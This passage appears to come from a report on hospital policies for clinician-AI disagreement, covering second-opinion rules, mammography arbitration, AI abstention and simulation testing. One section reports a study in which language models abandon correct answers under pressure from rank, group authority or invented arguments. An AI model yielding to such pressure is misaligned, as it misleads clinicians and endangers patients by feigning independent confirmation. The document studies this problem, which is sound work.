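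Finally, the policy must name who makes the final decision and set a default in case that person doesn't come. For the woman with a fever, a complete rule might place her at level 2 for now if the nurse and the AI disagree about whether she belongs at level 2 or level 3. The nurse would call the shift physician, who would examine her within ten minutes without having seen either rating, and then decide. If the physician didn't come in time, she would stay at level 2.

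### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), ethicists at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, propose a general rule for when a physician needs a second opinion in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. Under this "rule of disagreement", a physician makes a diagnosis, and an AI then assesses the same evidence. The physician may proceed if the two diagnoses agree, but another physician must give an opinion if they conflict.

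The argument starts from two qualified human doctors who have studied the same evidence, so their opinions deserve equal weight. When they disagree, the doctor in charge should become less confident in her diagnosis, and she should justify it if she keeps it. She can usually do so, because the two doctors can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence.

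Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI cannot take part in that exchange. Tools that explain its output show which features of the data were associated with the result, but the doctor has to supply the medical interpretation. Her reasons will not change the output, so she is left with a conflicting diagnosis that she can neither confirm nor rebut. The AI's good track record does not solve this, because it would only decide the dispute in favour of one side, and the AI cannot be held responsible if the decision is wrong.

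An AI's unexplained disagreement with a doctor has been compared to a colleague giving a contrary diagnosis and dying before explaining it. On this view, the doctor should ask someone else rather than simply adopt the diagnosis, however good the colleague's record was.

In their view, agreement between the physician and the AI raises no such problem. The physician can give reasons for her diagnosis and the AI has supplied some confirming evidence, so the hospital saves a second doctor's time. This depends on the physician making her diagnosis first. In a shorter article, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they warn that a physician could look at the AI's diagnosis and then adjust her own to match. They suggest software that responds only after she has committed to a diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics. They also exempt places without doctors,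 where the need for some diagnosis outweighs concerns about who is responsible for it.

Language models have since weakened one premise, because they give reasons and respond to the physician's. However, experiments described below show that they also respond to invented reasons.

### Objections from time, cost and treatment

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, argue that agreement between a physician and an AI also needs justification. Two doctors may reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they find out only by talking. A physician who takes the AI's matching output as confirmation must therefore explain why it counts as confirmation. They argue that if disagreement calls for another physician, agreement does too. But humans would then check every case twice and the AI would save no time, which Jongsma and Sand consider a possible reason to reject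 the rule.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, add two objections to seeking a second opinion about treatment. They imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An AI recommends a full dose of a drug that prevents clotting, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Finding another physician could delay urgent care, and that physician might propose a third option, leaving more disagreement than before.

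The physician could instead reconsider after seeing the AI's output and choose a short course of the drug. This is partial acceptance, which the rule of disagreement does not cover. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol can suit every disagreement. That seems right, but a ward still needs a default for its common cases. Their objections to the rule are strongest for treatment decisions with several reasonable options and weakest for a yes-or-no question that can wait an hour.

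### Errors that both make

The rule's main weakness is that it cannot catch mistakes the physician and the AI both make. How much this matters depends on how often their errors coincide. Suppose the physician must answer a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 patients. The physician, the AI and the colleague who settles disagreements are each right 90% of the time, and the colleague's errors are unrelated to the others'. Working alone, the physician would make 100 errors.

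| | Physician's and AI's errors are unrelated | Half of the physician's errors are also the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements sent to the colleague | 180 | 100 |
| Both wrong, so nobody checks | 10 | 50 |
| Errors left after the colleague decides | 28 | 60 |

The hospital with shared errors would appear to perform better because it has fewer disagreements and pays for fewer second opinions, but it makes more than twice as many mistakes.

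The AI and the physician are likely to make the same errors when developers trained the AI on clinicians' past judgements, when both rely on the same faulty record, or when the physician saw the AI's answer first. Having a colleague review every agreement would find most of these shared errors, but the first hospital would need 82 reviews for each shared error and the second would need 18. A hospital does not know its own figure at the outset, but it can estimate it by sending a random sample of agreements, perhaps 5%, to a colleague who knows neither answer. Sampling partly addresses Jongsma and Sand's point while keeping some of the time saved.

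### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening has used such a rule for years, with two humans in place of a physician and an AI. In the UK, two trained readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some centres send only disagreements to arbitration, where further readers decide. Others also send cases that both readers want to recall. In Germany, a mammogram goes to a consensus conference if either reader finds it suspicious. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, at least the two original readers and a head radiologist attend.

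*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested how arbitration works when one of the two readers is an AI. The researchers took past mammograms from two London centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI system. Then 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to them, with and without the AI. The final analysis covered 45,602 women, whom the researchers followed for 39 months to see who developed cancer.

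| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to arbitration, centre 1 (disagreements only) | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Sent to arbitration, centre 2 (all suspected cases) | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Recalled after arbitration, both centres | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women, both centres | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The small differences in recall and detection could be due to chance, so the AI's benefit was saving labour. Even with the extra arbitration, total reading time fell by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

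Most of the AI's apparent gain in cancer detection disappeared when people arbitrated. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same system on 115,973 women and calculated that replacing the second reader with it would raise detection by about 18%, but that figure counted cancers flagged before arbitration.

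Before arbitration, the human reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of interval cancers (those missed at screening and found before the next round), compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the shares were 8.8% and 5.9%, so most of the advantage had disappeared. Human reader and AI also shared errors. Neither had flagged about two-thirds of the interval cancers, so a rule that refers only disagreements would not have sent those women to a third person. Some of these tumours were probably not yet visible.

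### How panels treat the AI's flags

Arbitrators may dismiss AI flags because most are false alarms, or because they trust an AI less than a colleague. Two studies allow a comparison. Both added AI as a third reader and had a panel discuss every mammogram that any of the three readers had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) covered 15,356 women in Germany, and the percentages below come from its published counts.

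| Who flagged the mammogram | Sweden: recalled | Sweden: cancer among those recalled | Germany: recalled | Germany: cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 17% | 7% |
| One radiologist, not the AI | 14.2% | 3.4% | – | – |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | – | – |
| One or both radiologists, not the AI | – | – | 40% | 3% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | – | – |
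| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | – | – |
| AI and one or both radiologists | – | – | 76% | 33% |

In Sweden, panels recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged by only one radiologist. Yet AI-only flags led to about 10 detected cancers per 1,000, compared with about 5 per 1,000 for single-radiologist flags. In Germany, both kinds of flag led to about 12 detected cancers per 1,000, although panels recalled the AI-only cases less than half as often.

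This looks like distrust of the AI, and the set-up may encourage it. A radiologist who flagged a mammogram can sit on the German panel and argue for a recall, while a case flagged only by the AI has no such advocate. But the figures do not prove that panels should have recalled more of the AI's cases. The panels may have picked out the few AI flags that looked like cancer and correctly dismissed the rest. Only later follow-up of the women whose flags were dismissed can settle this, and AuntMinnie's report says that the Swedish researchers had not yet done it.

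In Warren and colleagues' study, which did have follow-up, arbitrators overruled the AI for 2,307 women who turned out not to have cancer and 93 who did. Recalling all 2,400 would have meant about 25 needless recalls for each woman with cancer, compared with about 4 among the women the arbitrators did recall. By the programme's usual standard, dismissing these flags as a group was reasonable.

In some of the 93 cases, the AI was also right only by luck. The researchers knew the tumour's position for 84 of the women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked only the wrong place. In another 24 it had marked the tumour and nothing else. A better arrangement might save these 24 cases. Arbitrators often relied on earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. The researchers suggest including those images in its assessment and showing how confident it is about each mark.

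Panels also dismiss correct human suspicions. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, a study of a Swiss programme, found that in 26.1% of interval cancers, radiologists had discussed an abnormality at the previous screening, though it was not necessarily the later cancer. They investigated about half of these cases further and found nothing, and dismissed the rest after discussion.

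### Replacing a reader, adding one or choosing who gets one

Lehnen and colleagues report that adding the AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists raised detection from 105 cancers to 115. The ten extra cancers required 861 more panel discussions and 149 more recalls, or about 86 discussions and 15 recalls each. Nine of the ten were invasive, and all nine were of a relatively slow-growing type. A good reason not to let the AI work alone is that it missed 13 cancers that radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called "triple-negative".

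A version that takes less staff time sends cases flagged only by the AI to a single radiologist instead of the full panel. Lehnen and colleagues cite a study by Ng and colleagues in which this approach detected 7% more cancers than ordinary double reading.

The AI can also select which cases get a second opinion. In MASAI, the large Swedish trial described earlier, it sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the others to one, and it showed its findings to the radiologists as they read. Detection rose while recalls stayed stable. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that using AI to sort cases reduced recalls by 11% on average. Where AI acted as an independent reader, the change in recalls ranged from a 20% fall to a 90% rise, depending on how often it disagreed with the humans and how the programme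 settled disagreements. Pooled detection was almost the same as with two human readers. A programme that buys an AI reader without choosing a rule for settling disagreements therefore leaves much of the effect undetermined.

### When the AI withholds its suggestion

The AI can also start a deferral by abstaining, or withholding its suggestion and passing the case to a human. The simplest way is to exclude fixed categories of cases. The Google system did not read mammograms from women who had implants or did not have exactly four images, so 8.7% of the women in the London study would still have needed two human readers.

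A more flexible form has the AI make no suggestion when its estimated chance of being right falls below a cut-off. This works only if the AI is *calibrated*, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. An overconfident AI will make suggestions in cases it should defer.

Confidence alone ignores how well the clinician would do. Some systems are therefore trained to choose between the AI and the clinician. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is wrong about a particular kind of case, *h* the probability that a clinician working alone is wrong, and *w* the cost of the clinician's time, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error. The system should hand over the case when

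*a* > *h* + *w*.

Suppose *w* is 0.02. If the AI is wrong on 8% of unusual rashes and clinicians on 3%, the system should pass those cases to clinicians, even though the AI is usually right. It should keep blurred scans if the AI is wrong on 30% of them and clinicians on 40%, even though the AI is unsure. Computer scientists call this "learning to defer", where "defer" means handing a case over.

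To learn *h*, developers need records of decisions clinicians made without the AI's help on the same kinds of cases. Such records become scarce once everyone uses the AI, and they go out of date as staff change. A department-wide average may also be wrong for the nurse on duty.

Evidence on clinicians' views of abstention comes mainly from *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. It covered AI that would issue prescriptions without a physician reviewing each one. Utah is testing a system that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Respondents compared two AIs that pass low-confidence cases to a clinician with one that never does, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better for patient safety. The AI with calibrated confidence scored 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. If the middle of the scale means no difference,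 respondents considered unreliable escalation less safe than none, perhaps because it gives false reassurance. About two-thirds said they would not permit AI prescribing without calibrated escalation.

The cut-off determines how much work reaches clinicians and which errors reach patients. The clinicians did not reach a majority on who should set it, although 59.5% chose some kind of organisation, such as a regulator or an independent clinical board. Only 5.3% chose the AI company, so a hospital that leaves the cut-off at the supplier's setting goes against what nearly all of these clinicians wanted.

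Survey respondents also said what the screen should show when the AI defers on a case. If the evidence supported several treatments, 71.0% wanted to see the competing options and 15.3% wanted no suggestion. If the AI had data on too few similar patients, 46.9% wanted no suggestion and 36.9% still wanted the options. Under a policy based on these answers, the screen could show alternatives in ambiguous cases and only the patient's data in unfamiliar ones. But most respondents worked in one university hospital system, and the cases were hypothetical. Their preferences also do not show whether hiding unreliable predictions improves decisions, which researchers have begun to test in simulation.

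An abstention should also look different from a reassuring result. If the screen is blank, a busy nurse may assume the AI found nothing wrong. A message that the AI has not assessed this patient, with the name of the person to call, avoids that mistake.

### Queues and repeated postponement

Queues for second opinions can grow much faster than the number of referrals. Suppose a panel can settle an average of 10 cases a day, and that cases arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. Under the standard formula, the average time from referral to decision is 1/(10 − *r*) days, where *r* is the number of referrals a day. With 8 referrals a day, a decision takes half a day on average. A 22% increase in referrals, like the one at the second London centre, raises that to more than four days. At the first centre, arbitrations rose by 142%. A panel that was already fairly busy could not handle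 that increase, and its queue would grow until someone added staff or changed the rule.

Kelly and colleagues note that some screening services use radiographers to read mammograms but not to arbitrate. In those services, AI could free many hours of radiographers' time and still leave too few arbitrators.

The AI's cut-off can also be wrong on the first day. When Kelly and colleagues ran the system silently on new patients at two screening services, it initially flagged 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the cut-offs using mammograms from several years earlier. After about two weeks they raised the cut-offs, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. If the system had been live, the panels would have received the extra cases. A silent trial lets a hospital work out how large a panel it needs before patients depend on it. Raising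 the cut-off to shorten a queue is sometimes necessary, but it moves the institution toward parsimony, so the people who chose the stance should approve it.

Repeated postponement is harder to notice because each delay seems small. In the earlier example with M = 9, a second opinion carried a penalty of 0.3 points, and deferral stopped being worthwhile once the penalty reached 0.9. Three rounds of deferral add up to 0.9, so they aren't worthwhile even if the last one gives a perfect answer. But a clinician who has already waited twice considers only the next 0.3, so one more test can always seem worthwhile.

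A policy can prevent clinicians from deferring a decision indefinitely by setting a deadline that runs from the first deferral and does not reset. Anyone who wants to defer again should have to name the new information they expect and say how it could change the decision. If no plausible result would change it, the clinician should act now. Handing the patient to the next shift should not count as a decision, so the policy needs to name who takes over the deadline.

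### Asking a language model again

A clinician who disagrees with a language model can tell it that it is wrong, ask again, and within seconds get something that looks like a second opinion. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* by giving three models 308 exam-style cases with five possible answers each, and varying who disagreed and how.

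The models switched to a specialist's answer more often than to the same answer from a medical student. Claude Sonnet 5 switched from its own answer to the student's in 3.5% of cases and to the specialist's in 14.4%. The rates for GPT-4o, an older model, were 2.0% and 12.8%. The difference was smaller for Qwen3.7-plus, at 3.1% and 5.8%.

The researchers then tested how GPT-4o responded to group pressure and to arguments. When one physician named a wrong answer, the model changed a correct answer in only 1.4% of cases, but the rate was 22.0% with three physicians and 24.1% with a hospital review committee. Adding a statement that a guideline supported the model's original answer cut these rates to 1.3% or less, although the model had not checked any guideline. A plausible but invented argument for a wrong answer overturned 31.2% of correct answers, compared with 1.2% for disagreement without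 an argument.

Openness to argument is also useful, since GPT-4o corrected its wrong answers in 93.5% of cases when the clinician gave a valid argument for the right one. But its agreement is weak evidence that an argument is valid. Newer models may be harder to mislead, though the results for Claude Sonnet 5 suggest that rank still influences their answers.

This creates a loophole in the rule of disagreement. A physician who wants to avoid calling a colleague can argue with the model until its answer matches her diagnosis, then record that the AI confirmed it. She may do so in good faith, believing she has won the argument on its merits. The hospital should therefore apply the rule to the model's first answer, which the software generates and stores before anyone enters the clinician's opinion. Later answers can inform her decision, but they should not remove the requirement to call a colleague.

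Sometimes the clinician has a fact that the model lacked, as Adam Hart did when he noticed the dialysis catheter. She can add the fact to the record and run the case again in a new session, leaving out her opinion and job title. If the answer changes, the new fact is probably the reason, though answers can also vary between runs. For a dangerous decision, she should still ask a person who can look at the patient.

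## Testing a policy in simulation before clinicians use it

A policy on AI suggestions combines a stance, an override rule, a screen design and a procedure for second opinions, and staff responses to the combination are hard to predict. Trying each combination on patients would be slow and sometimes dangerous, so institutions can test policies in simulation first. Either software simulates the clinician, or real clinicians treat imaginary patients. The difference matters because simulated clinicians do only what their programmers specified.

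### 480,000 simulated decisions

SimClinician, which Cenacchi and colleagues published in December 2025, simulates psychologists who review an AI's ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). For each of 276 recorded clinical interviews, the AI rates depression from 0 to 4 and PTSD from 0 to 2, and a formula combines the two ratings into a risk score from 0 to 100. A dashboard displays the result beside evidence from the interview, such as long silences and negative wording, with buttons to accept, override upward, override downward or defer.

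The researchers varied the stance (safety, parsimony or deferral) and four features of the work: whether overriding took an extra confirming click, whether the risk appeared as a number or a coloured band, whether the screen included explanations, and whether time was short. They ran 10,000 simulated cases for each of the 48 combinations, so every interview appears about 36 times in each. Running this many cases measures the program's behaviour precisely but adds no new patients.

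Under the safety stance, the simulated psychologists accepted about 94% of the AI's ratings and overrode most of the rest with higher ones. Under parsimony, they overrode about 61% with lower ratings and accepted the rest. Under the deferral stance, they accepted some ratings, overrode others with lower ones and deferred on some. The confirming click raised acceptance by 22.9 percentage points across all three stances, and Cenacchi and colleagues call it a "low-cost, high-yield intervention".

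### Where the 22.9 points come from

The program chooses each response in four steps:

1. It gives confirming (accepting) a score of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.2, depending on whether the AI's risk score is high, middling or low.
2. It gives overriding upward a score if the AI rated depression 2 or 3, or PTSD 1. It gives overriding downward a score if the AI rated depression 0 or 1 and PTSD 0. The stance determines how large these scores are.
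3. It adds a little random noise, divides each score by the total to get probabilities, and draws one response at random.
4. If friction is on and the draw is an override whose probability is below a set level, the program changes it to a confirmation.

If a case has a confirming score of 0.5 and, for illustration, an upward score of 0.3, then without noise the probability of confirming is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The probability of overriding upward is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, so the simulated psychologist makes about 375 upward overrides in 1,000 such cases. If the friction level is 0.4, the program turns all of these overrides into confirmations because 0.375 is below 0.4, and acceptance rises from 62.5% to 100%.

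If the upward score were 0.35 instead, the probability of overriding would be about 0.41, and the same friction would change nothing. Real clicks, unlike this simulated friction, deter some people some of the time.

The fourth step can turn an override into a confirmation but never the reverse, so friction could not have lowered acceptance under this rule at any setting. The gain follows from the code and is not evidence about how people behave. It is useful to check whether any simulation's main result could have come out the other way. The trials that asked real clinicians to justify antibiotics are much better evidence that friction changes behaviour.

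The rule also removes the wrong overrides, because it keeps habitual ones and removes occasional ones. When the AI's risk score is low, confirming scores only 0.2, so a downward score of 0.3 gives a 60% chance of overriding. That is well above the friction level of 0.4, so friction doesn't remove these habitual overrides. In a real clinic, an occasional override is more likely to reflect something unusual about the patient.

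The click mainly stopped simulated psychologists from lowering the AI's ratings, though Cenacchi and colleagues present it partly as a guard against needless escalation. It reduced upward overrides by only 2 to 3 points under the safety and deferral stances, and there were almost none to reduce under parsimony. On average, upward overrides account for less than 2 points of the 22.9-point reduction in overrides, and nearly all of the rest must come from downward overrides. If a hospital had chosen parsimony, the click would weaken that stance.

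### Psychologists without opinions

The most serious limitation is that the simulated psychologists cannot see the patient. Their scores depend only on the AI's ratings and the stance. The printed formula leaves out the silences and wording shown on the dashboard, so the simulated psychologists cannot notice something the AI missed and override it for that reason. If the AI rates a patient 0 for both conditions, a simulated psychologist can override downward but can override upward only through noise. This matters because a safety stance should especially protect patients whose condition the AI misses.

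A downward override changes nothing for that patient, because the ratings are already at their minimum. The printed code still marks the response as an override, but the definitions below it describe an override as a changed rating. If the researchers counted overrides as the code does, some of parsimony's 61% may not have changed anyone's care.

Upward overrides have the opposite fault, because each one raises both ratings. If the AI rates a patient 2 for depression and 0 for PTSD, a psychologist who thinks the depression rating is too low cannot raise it and still accept the PTSD rating. The override also raises the PTSD rating to 1, and the risk score goes from 30 to 65.

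The printed rule scores only three actions (overriding downward, confirming and overriding upward) and draws one of them, so it cannot produce a deferral. The results nevertheless include deferrals, so some other part of the program must generate them, and readers cannot tell what makes a simulated psychologist postpone a decision. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a deferral policy would work.

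The researchers also report that the software took less than about 139 milliseconds for 95% of decisions, and they conclude that friction barely slows the work. But this figure doesn't include the time a clinician would take, which would be longer even for reading a sentence, and longer still for reconsidering a diagnosis.

Finally, the paper does not show whether the accepted ratings were correct. The interviews came with questionnaire scores for both conditions, but the paper does not compare the final decisions with them. It reports that the AI's estimated probabilities of PTSD were off by about 17 percentage points on average and were usually too low, so accepting more of them could mean missing more cases of PTSD.

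SimClinician is more convincing as a test of software. It presses the same browser buttons a psychologist would, so it can expose a broken button or an unlogged response before any clinician encounters it. Cenacchi and colleagues warn against mistaking simulated gains for clinical ones and recommend a small pilot with real clinicians, whose responses can then replace the simulation's invented settings.

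### Accepting only bad news

A simulation is more informative if its clinicians start with real opinions. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) took those opinions from the records of two emergency departments, one at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and one in Boston. For triage, the opinions were the urgency levels that staff had assigned in about 60,000 Vanderbilt visits and 394,000 Boston visits, and the AI predicted intensive care within 24 hours or death. For discharge, the opinions were the decisions to admit patients or send them home, and the AI predicted a return to the emergency department within 30 days.

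The simulated clinician changes the recorded decision only if the AI predicts that the patient is sicker than the clinician thought. The clinician always accepts such a warning for patients who are elderly, take several medicines, have at least five chronic conditions or arrive with a severe complaint, and accepts it 20% of the time for everyone else. In triage, accepting the warning moves a patient from level 2 to level 1, or from level 3, 4 or 5 to level 2.

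Brown and colleagues based this asymmetry on research showing that clinicians hesitate to dismiss warnings for legal reasons. It also avoids a problem with old records, where staff's caution can look mistaken because quick treatment kept the patient from deteriorating. But the rule encodes a safety stance, so the simulation cannot show what happens when clinicians accept false reassurance, and it cannot help test a parsimony stance.

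The researchers then tried three versions of an "auditor", a second model that hides the AI's prediction when it is likely to be wrong or uncertain. When the auditor hides a prediction, the clinician's original decision stands.

They scored each arrangement by the chance that it ranks a patient who had the bad outcome as higher risk than one who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

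| | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians see every prediction | Auditor hides some predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding the AI's predictions lost most of the benefit in triage, where the AI ranked patients better than the clinicians did. It prevented most of the damage in discharge decisions, where the clinicians did better. Vanderbilt was the only site where hiding predictions also beat the clinicians working alone. A hospital considering an auditor should therefore first find out whether its AI or its staff is better at the task.

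The discharge scores need some caution because about half of the patients were counted as returning within 30 days, which seems very high. The clinicians were also deciding who needed a bed that day, not predicting who would return.

An auditor can also hide good predictions. Brown and colleagues tested an AI built to look up the right answer and give it 95% of the time. On Vanderbilt triage, clinicians who saw all its predictions scored 0.941. With one of the auditors, they scored 0.772, the same as with no AI, so that auditor had apparently hidden almost all the useful predictions.

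The researchers varied the 20% acceptance rate and their findings held, but they did not test what happens if either acceptance rule is wrong. They also checked whether hiding predictions widened accuracy gaps between patients of different races, ages and sexes. Where the AI outperformed the clinicians, at least one auditor improved on the clinicians' accuracy without widening those gaps.

### What clinicians do when the prediction is hidden

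Hiding a bad prediction will work as it did in simulation only if clinicians then decide as they would have without an AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, drawn from real patients. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these, or none.

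The clinicians worked through three cases alone and then six with an AI that gave a separate prediction for each disease. A random half of the clinicians saw every prediction. For the others, the researchers hid all the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and told them on screen that the model "defers to you". Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm they understood this to mean that the AI might or might not have predicted the disease, and that they should make their own assessment.

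The results below cover only the predictions that the researchers had marked for hiding:

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a disease the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a disease the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the extra needless treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Among 100 patients who had the disease and whose predictions were hidden, clinicians left 42 untreated. A simulation that assumes clinicians act as they would without AI would give a figure of 31.

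Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may read a missing prediction as a sign that the disease is absent, or may focus on the diseases with a visible prediction. The increase in missed treatment was 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and 2 points among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group included more physicians, so experience with these tools may not explain the difference.

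These were online cases with no real patient waiting, and the researchers knew which predictions were wrong, which an auditor in a working hospital would not. Even so, the result suggests that when a hospital lets its AI abstain, a clear message that the AI has not given an opinion may not be enough. Under a safety stance, the hospital could also require the clinician to record a decision on the screen about each disease for which the AI abstained.

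### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Written cases leave out the patient, the nurse and the equipment. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) instead asked 38 intensive-care doctors to treat six patients with sepsis in a simulation suite in London, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

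For each patient, the doctor first chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion, or a second opinion if they were already senior. They then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had written. The researchers made two of the six recommendations unsafe through extreme overdosing or underdosing. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that other doctors who piloted the cases agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

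After seeing the recommendation, the doctors said how far they agreed with it, whether they now wanted senior help, and whether they would stop a machine that was about to give those doses automatically. Asking these questions separately is useful because a doctor may prefer another dose without thinking the AI's dose is dangerous. An ordinary override log would record both kinds of disagreement in the same way.

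The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports that 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe advice, but this includes doctors who only asked for senior help. The 92% therefore combines overrides with deferrals, while the 29% for safe advice counts only overrides.

The 92% figure is weaker evidence for deferral than it appears. After unsafe advice, doctors asked for help in 57% of cases. If the doctors who failed to stop the advice asked for help as often as the others, they would have referred about 10 of the remaining 17 percentage points of cases to a senior colleague, bringing the total to about 93%. The reported figure is almost the same, so it gives no evidence that these doctors were especially aware of their doubt. No senior colleague came in the simulation, where asking for help had no downside and the researchers assumed it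 would work. On a night shift, asking may have a downside and may not work.

Still, doctors did defer more often after unsafe advice. They wanted help in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation, 57% after an unsafe one and 36% after a safe one. Junior doctors wanted help more often than senior doctors (70% versus 28%), so a hospital that gives such a tool to junior staff needs enough senior staff to respond when they ask for help.

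Half of the doctors wore eye-tracking glasses that worked throughout. These doctors looked at the AI's screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanation, the chart, the monitor or the patient mannequin. In the earlier sepsis study, many clinicians had said they would want to examine the patient. A deferral policy that relies on a recheck should probably include an on-screen prompt for it.

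In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to persuade the doctor to let the AI proceed. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and allowed an unsafe dose. That is too few to estimate a reliable rate, but written cases would not have revealed the effect at all.

The 83% probably overstates how well doctors would catch unsafe advice at work. In the simulation, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, which probably kept the doctors alert, and they had no other patients to look after. How often doctors stop safe advice also matters more in practice. If only 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 8 of them and about 287 safe ones, so only about 1 in 36 of the stopped recommendations would be unsafe.

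Real clinicians can also adapt an AI's advice freely, which neither SimClinician nor the Vanderbilt program allows. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical-care physicians advice on six difficult cases in which the AI was often wrong. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it. They adapted the weak advice, probably because seeing it led them to reconsider the case. A program in which clinicians can only keep their first answer, take the AI's or move one step up or down would miss much of this.

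### From simulation to a pilot

Each kind of test is suited to a different part of the policy, so the order matters:

| Stage | Who responds to the AI | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Computer simulation | Software | Whether buttons and logs work, and what follows from a set of assumptions |
| Rehearsal | Clinicians, treating invented or past patients | How clinicians respond to advice that the testers know is wrong |
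| Silent running | Nobody | How accurate the AI is on local patients, and how many alerts and disagreements to expect |
| Pilot | Clinicians, treating current patients | How staff respond during ordinary work, and how much time it takes |

A hospital can do much of the computer simulation in a spreadsheet by putting its own cut-offs and costs into the earlier example of 1,000 patients. It should test a wide range of assumptions about how clinicians behave and drop any policy that works only if they behave perfectly.

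Simulations should include both false alarms and false reassurance from the AI, since a test with only false alarms cannot show whether staff resist false reassurance. Deliberately giving clinicians bad advice about a real patient would be unethical, so simulation is the right place to test this. Some scenarios should also have a second opinion arrive late or not at all, so that staff have to use the policy's default.

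In silent running, also called a silent trial or shadow mode, the AI processes current patients' data but clinicians do not see its output. *The silent trial*, from 2022, shows why good results on old data are not enough. An AI that predicted which infants had a blocked kidney scored 0.90 in development, on the same scale as the Vanderbilt models, but 0.50 in silent running, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the balance between left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the developers dealt with these problems, the AI scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data. Simulating clinicians could not have revealed the fault, because it lay in the data that reached the AI.

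Silent running also gives a hospital a record of what its clinicians decide without the AI. The hospital can compare those decisions with the AI's hidden suggestions and with patients' outcomes to estimate how often the clinicians and the AI are wrong, then use these estimates to replace the invented numbers in its spreadsheet. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) add in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* that a silent trial can help a hospital choose cut-offs, test the fit with daily work and check whether the AI is fair to local patients. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a National Health Service (NHS) evaluation that used its silent results to configure the software and prepare its formal safety documents.

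A silent run should last longer when serious cases are rarer. In the Vanderbilt triage data, 5.9% of patients went to intensive care within a day or died. A department with the same rate would need about 1,700 visits to collect 100 such patients, or roughly five weeks at 50 visits a day. If the AI missed 20 of the 100, its true miss rate would probably lie between 12% and 28%. That range is narrow enough to reject a poor tool but too wide to choose between two good ones. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The run tested a model that predicts length of stay on 1,052 admissions. The team checked the results month by month, which can reveal a gradual decline in the model's performance.

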